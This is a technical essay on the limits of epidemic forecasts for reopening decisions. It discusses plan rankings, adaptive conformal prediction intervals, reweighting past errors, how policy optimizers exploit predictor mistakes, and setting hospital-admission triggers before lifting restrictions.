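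### When a ranking is usable

A ministry may need to know only which of two plans is safer. Errors that affect both plans equally cancel out when the plans are compared, so the ranking can be right even if both predicted levels are wrong. For example, SL-BiLEM's rankings mostly stayed the same under changes to its basic transmission rate that greatly altered the estimated effects.

The earlier formula R = 3 × (1 − a × s) × (1 − b × c) shows when this works. Suppose plan A keeps restrictions at a strictness of 0.5 and plan B at 0.2.

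| Rule and behaviour | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions explain everything (a = 0.7, b = 0) | 1.95 | 2.58 |
| Caution matters (a = 0.4, b = 0.5) and stays at 1 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Caution matters and falls to 0.7 under plan A only | 1.56 | 1.38 |

The first two rows give different levels, but plan A is safer in both. In the third, plan B is safer because people respond differently to the two plans. This could happen if the government presents plan A as the end of the emergency and plan B as a trial. In this example, caution under plan A only has to fall below 0.85 for plan B to become safer.

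A ranking is also unreliable if one plan is familiar and the other is not, since the errors in their forecasts then have little in common. The ranking may also change with the forecast horizon, because a plan that delays infections can look best in August and worst in December. Some rankings come from the model's design rather than from data. For example, Cognizant's network ranked the stricter of two otherwise identical policies as better because it could never predict that a looser policy would reduce the next day's growth.

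Even a correct ranking cannot settle whether hospitals will cope. In every row of the table, both plans let the epidemic grow.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to correct intervals as outcomes arrive. The method adjusts an allowed miss rate α, which sets how much of the distribution of past errors the interval leaves out:

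αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α* − missₜ)

Here α* is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. For 90% intervals, α* is 0.10, so with γ = 0.05 each miss lowers the allowed miss rate by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005. The table shows weekly one-week-ahead forecasts, starting with the first miss after a reopening.

| Week | Allowed miss rate | Interval | Outcome |
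|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% | Outside |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Outside |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% | Outside |
| 4 | −0.035 | Unbounded | Inside |

Once the allowed rate is below zero, the interval includes every possible number, so it cannot miss. The rate then rises by 0.005 a week, and the interval stays unbounded for seven weeks. Coverage over these ten weeks is 70%, but a hospital could not have used any of the ten intervals, because three missed and seven were unbounded. A smaller step avoids such jumps but reacts more slowly. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used for daily stock-market data, the rate would fall below zero only after 23 misses in a row.

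The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of data, but only in the long run. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, the average miss rate over T forecasts is within 19/T of the target. After 20 weeks, that allows a difference of 95 percentage points, so it guarantees almost nothing. The limit falls to 10 points only after 190 weeks. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over the whole stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

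*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) explains that guaranteeing coverage at a particular moment, without any assumptions about the data, would require infinitely wide intervals. A better update rule cannot remove this limit, so the adaptive method gives no useful guarantee for a policy that no government has tried. It adjusts its intervals only after the first ones have missed the outcome, and by then the restrictions have already been lifted.

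One variant of their own method adjusts the interval's width directly. With a step of 500 admissions and a target of 90%, each miss widens the interval by 450 admissions on each side of the forecast, and each success narrows it by 50. The interval stays finite, but it will keep missing if the forecast's error grows by more than 450 admissions a week.

### Reweighting old data

Another approach, described by Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), gives more weight to the past errors that are most relevant to the new conditions. It weights each past error by how common its conditions are in the new setting divided by how common they were in the old one. In a test on aircraft-wing noise, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes after an artificial shift, while correctly weighted ones covered 90.8%.

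Reweighting past errors requires some overlap between the old and new conditions. Suppose 5 of 100 past weeks had loose restrictions after a peak, and such weeks will make up 80% of the new period. Each of the five gets a weight of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each of the others gets 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. A common formula for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives about 8 weeks instead of 100. If none of the past weeks had loose restrictions after a peak, the weight would require division by zero, and reweighting could not estimate the forecaster's errors in such weeks.

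Weighting past weeks by mobility also requires the relation between inputs and outcome to stay the same. If a given level of mobility spreads the virus less after a lockdown than before it, the weighting will reproduce the old relation more precisely, but the forecast interval may still be wrong.

### What adaptive methods achieve on epidemic data

Adaptive methods clearly improve average calibration. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) adjusted 15 teams' forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states. Calibration improved for every team at every horizon from one to four weeks, with little change in the overall score. These averages cover 68 to 152 weeks per team, so they do not show what happened just after a policy change. Feedback also arrives later for longer horizons, which weakens the theoretical guarantee. If weekly four-week-ahead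 forecasts start to fail on the day of a reopening, the third miss becomes known only six weeks after the reopening, when an epidemic that doubles every two weeks will have grown eightfold.

Evidence from other places can speed up the correction, although the first country to reopen has no other country's errors to learn from. In California's winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's 80% intervals for deaths four weeks ahead contained only 2 of 10 outcomes. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues raised this to 7 of 10, partly by learning from the ensemble's errors in other states. *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* (Li and Rodríguez, 2024) also describes a method that learns from other regions. It was trained on only ten weeks of data before the 2021–22 winter season and then used to forecast COVID-19 admissions for 28 weeks. It soon became fairly well calibrated,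 while the competing methods were still poorly calibrated in week ten.

Prediction intervals can also be poor even when their coverage is good. In a test on US influenza forecasts, *AdaptiveConformal* (2023) found that the intervals widened after a model had predicted too little illness for much of the 2011–12 season. Because the intervals were symmetric, their lower limits became unrealistically low. In a separate simulation where the noise suddenly increased halfway through, two of the four algorithms had too little coverage after the increase, probably because their settings were based on data from before it.

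In more stable conditions, forecast intervals can contain most outcomes with or without these methods. *TREA-Net* (2026) used sequentially updated 90% intervals for dengue eight weeks ahead, and they contained nearly all outcomes in four examples from Malaysia and Mexico. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that 90% intervals two weeks ahead often had close to 90% coverage without correcting them in this way. Coverage for influenza still dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

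### Why an optimizer finds the predictor's mistakes

The analyst's task is harder if a program chose the policy by searching for the one with the best forecast. Suppose that 100 policies would all lead to a daily growth ratio of 1.01, and that the predictor's errors for them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.985 on average. The program selects the policy with that prediction, which implies that cases will fall by 60% in 60 days, when they will actually rise by 82%.

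The search also favours unfamiliar policies, because the predictor makes larger errors on them. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.003 for 50 of the policies, which are familiar, and 0.02 for another 50, which are untried. The program chooses the policy with the lowest score. The table gives the average score of the best-looking policy in each group after adding a penalty for uncertainty.

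| Penalty | Best familiar policy | Best untried policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.003 | 0.965 |
| 2 standard deviations | 1.009 | 1.005 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.012 | 1.025 |

A penalty of two standard deviations is too small here, and a search over more policies would need a larger one. The penalty also depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. If the method assigns an untried policy the low uncertainty of a familiar one, the program will exploit that error too.

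Limiting the search is cruder but relies less on that estimate. The program could consider only combinations of restrictions that several countries have used for at least a month, or change only one restriction at a time. This may exclude a good new policy, such as opening workplaces in alternate weeks, but the government can test that policy separately in a few places. The analyst should also evaluate the chosen policy with a model that wasn't used in the search, because scoring it with the same predictor, as the XPRIZE contest did, repeats the predictor's mistakes.

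Ordinary reweighting does not account for such a search, because it assumes that the new conditions do not depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes weights that correct for cases where they do, called "feedback covariate shift". These weights can account for how the program chose a policy, but they cannot make up for a lack of data on untried policies.

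### Reopen in steps and set the triggers first

If the forecast cannot support a full reopening, the government can start with a small step that it could reverse. Reversing the step would not undo the infections it caused, and people may not comply with the same restriction twice. But a small step puts fewer people at risk if the forecast is wrong, and it produces data that the forecaster lacked. Opening some regions, ideally chosen at random, a few weeks before others helps to separate the effect of the step from the effects of season and variants, although travel between regions blurs the comparison.

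Before lifting restrictions, the government should decide at what number of daily hospital admissions it will stop or reverse the lifting. Suppose hospitals can admit 1,000 patients a day, and admissions keep growing for 21 days after a decision to restore restrictions. The trigger is then 1,000 / g²¹ admissions a day, where g is the fastest daily growth ratio the government wants to guard against.

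| Fastest growth ratio | Growth during the delay | Trigger, admissions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | × 1.9 | 538 |
| 1.05 | × 2.8 | 359 |
| 1.08 | × 5.0 | 199 |

This rule requires only a cautious limit on growth, not a forecast of August admissions. Setting the rule beforehand also makes bad news harder to explain away after a popular reopening.

The wait before the next step has to cover the slow change in behaviour and the delay before infections appear in hospital data. England's five-week intervals were barely long enough. The modellers should then score their saved forecast using the policy and behaviour that actually occurred, and retrain the model. Adding the new data may not be enough. If a model has 120 days of data under restrictions and 21 days after the first step, the restricted period will still dominate the fit unless an input distinguishes the two periods. The modellers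 should also report errors from the new period separately, so that the many earlier ones do not hide them.

### When to decline to give a number

An analyst should decline to give a single forecast with a 90% interval if the data contain no comparable reopening and plausible models disagree about whether the epidemic would grow or shrink. This rule would probably exclude the ministry's forecast of 3,000 admissions. It is best to agree on the rule before anyone sees the forecast, because the analyst may otherwise be tempted to decline only unwelcome forecasts.

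A serious objection to giving no forecast is that ministers have to decide anyway and may then rely on a worse guess from someone who has not studied the data. They may also take silence to mean that there is no danger.

The objection is a good reason to offer some guidance, but it does not justify an interval that the data cannot support. The analyst can still give a short-term forecast, which Altieri and colleagues point out is much easier to verify than a long-term one. The analyst can also project scenarios in which contacts return to 60%, 80% or 100% of normal. If ministers need probabilities for these scenarios, several epidemiologists can estimate them separately, provided the ministry labels the results as judgement and checks them later.

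The analyst can also calculate how much transmission can rise before the epidemic starts to grow. If the reproduction number under lockdown is 0.8, transmission can rise by 25% before the number reaches one. If the estimate ranges from 0.75 to 0.85, the limit is between 18% and 33%. This calculation uses only data from the lockdown, and ministers can compare each proposed step against the limit.
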